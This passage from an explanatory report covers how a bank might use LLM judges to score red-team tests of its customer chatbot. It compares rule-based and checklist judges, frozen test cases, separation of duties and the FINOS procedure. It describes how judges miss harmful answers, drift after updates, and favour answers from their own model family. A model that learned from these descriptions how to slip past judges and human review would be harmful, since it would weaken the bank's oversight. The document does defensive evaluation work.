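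Fixed rules can be badly wrong when the verdict depends on meaning. Mei and colleagues found this with a rule that counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. Rules work better for things software can check exactly, such as whether an answer contains an account number or a required risk warning.

A checklist replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict and a short justification for each criterion, so an officer can see which criterion an answer failed. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also suggest asking narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation, but did not test this.

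A bank can go further and write the whole decision as a program that an auditor can inspect. It might ask an LLM three questions:

1. Does the answer name a specific product?
2. Does it use a detail about this customer?
3. Does it prefer one product to another?

The program flags the answer if all three replies are "yes", as they should be for the fund recommendation. Anybody can read how the program combines the replies, and a lawyer can object to the definition of tailored advice without knowing how an LLM works. The LLM's reasons for each reply remain hidden, though, and one wrong reply is enough to make the program miss an answer it should flag. If the LLM answers each question correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the program catches only 86% of the answers that meet all three conditions.

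The definition can also miss serious harm. If the chatbot tells the 58-year-old to cash in a pension without naming a product, the program passes the answer. A broader LLM judge might catch this. The bank could run both and have people check the answers on which the two disagree.

### Frozen test cases

A supplier can improve a judge overall and still make it fail on cases that matter to the bank. According to *Who judges the LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Messiaen and Berenstein, 2026), the testing company Giskard checks for this by storing conversations, each with a fixed answer from the target and a verdict set by people. Whenever the developers change the judge, software runs it on all the stored cases and reports any verdict that differs from the expected one.

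Because the target's answers stay the same, any change in the verdict must come from the judge. The developers add cases from customer incidents, red-team exercises and earlier mistakes. Giskard sells testing software, and the article gives no error rates, so the article is better evidence that the method is practical than that it catches most problems.

The bank should also run the cases regularly to catch unannounced changes to a hosted judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, had each judge mark the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection to detect such changes.

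Twelve cases may be too few for yes-or-no verdicts. If an update changes 5% of verdicts at random, there is a 54% chance that none of the 12 will change. With 100 cases, the chance falls to 0.6%. Borderline answers are especially useful because their verdicts are more likely to change. Those verdicts can also change without an update, so the bank should first run the unchanged judge several times to see how many verdicts normally change.

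Frozen cases can't show how the judge handles new attacks. If developers keep adjusting the judge until it passes all of them, the cases also stop being an independent test. The bank should therefore keep some cases that the developers never see.

### Should every model come from a different supplier?

Organisations often divide sensitive tasks among several people so that nobody can both make a mistake and hide it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that NIST's security controls include both this principle and the protection of audit records against unauthorised changes. In a red-team run, this would mean that whoever writes the judge's instructions can't edit the log, and the team responsible for the chatbot doesn't decide which failures count.

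The same idea supports using models from different suppliers. The case is strongest for the judge and the target, since judges can favour answers from their own model family or from models trained on their text. There is less evidence that the red-team model and the judge should be different. In the CART experiments, when each model judged its own red-team tests, Gemini and GLM gave the highest failure rates of any judge, while DeepSeek and Grok gave the lowest. Each pairing ran only once, so these differences could be partly due to chance.

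Using three suppliers also requires three contracts and may expose customer data to more companies, and the suppliers' models may still share training data. If the bank can make only one change, it should choose a judge unrelated to the chatbot and have people check a sample of its verdicts.

### The FINOS procedure

Guidance for financial firms from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, combines several of these practices into one procedure. Other studies have tested parts of that procedure.

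| Step | Evidence | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Define what the judge should assess, with detailed criteria | Huang and colleagues found that missing criteria led to misleading results in jailbreak studies | The judge may still apply its own definition of harm |
| Choose a judge and write its instructions | Biskupski and Kleber found that general-purpose models mostly did better than specialised ones | One person labelled their test items, and wording affects verdicts |
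| Give the judge the answer, the original request and relevant documents | Burton and colleagues found that GPT-4o needed the original instructions to recognise a leak | The evidence is a few examples from a vendor |
| Compare the judge with human experts and refine it | Lee and colleagues tested ways to correct for the errors this reveals | Error rates can differ between targets and attacks |
| Use it during development and on samples of live answers | Messiaen and Berenstein describe a working system for retesting a judge | They give no error rates |
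| Have people review high-risk flags, low-confidence verdicts and a random sample of passes, and escalate serious problems | The sampling calculation limits how many misses are likely | Reviewers may disagree, and a judge can be confidently wrong |

FINOS reports no test of the whole procedure. It also doesn't say which details to store for each verdict or how large the random sample should be. It advises continuing to refine the judge against expert labels, but a judge tuned on one set of answers will look better on that set than on new ones, so the bank needs a second set of labelled answers for the final check.

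A bank could test the whole procedure by mixing 50 answers that its lawyers consider harmful into a day's ordinary chats and counting how many reach the team that has to fix them. If the judge flags 90% of the 50 and the reviewers confirm 90% of those, only about 40 will reach the team, even though each stage looks fairly reliable by itself.
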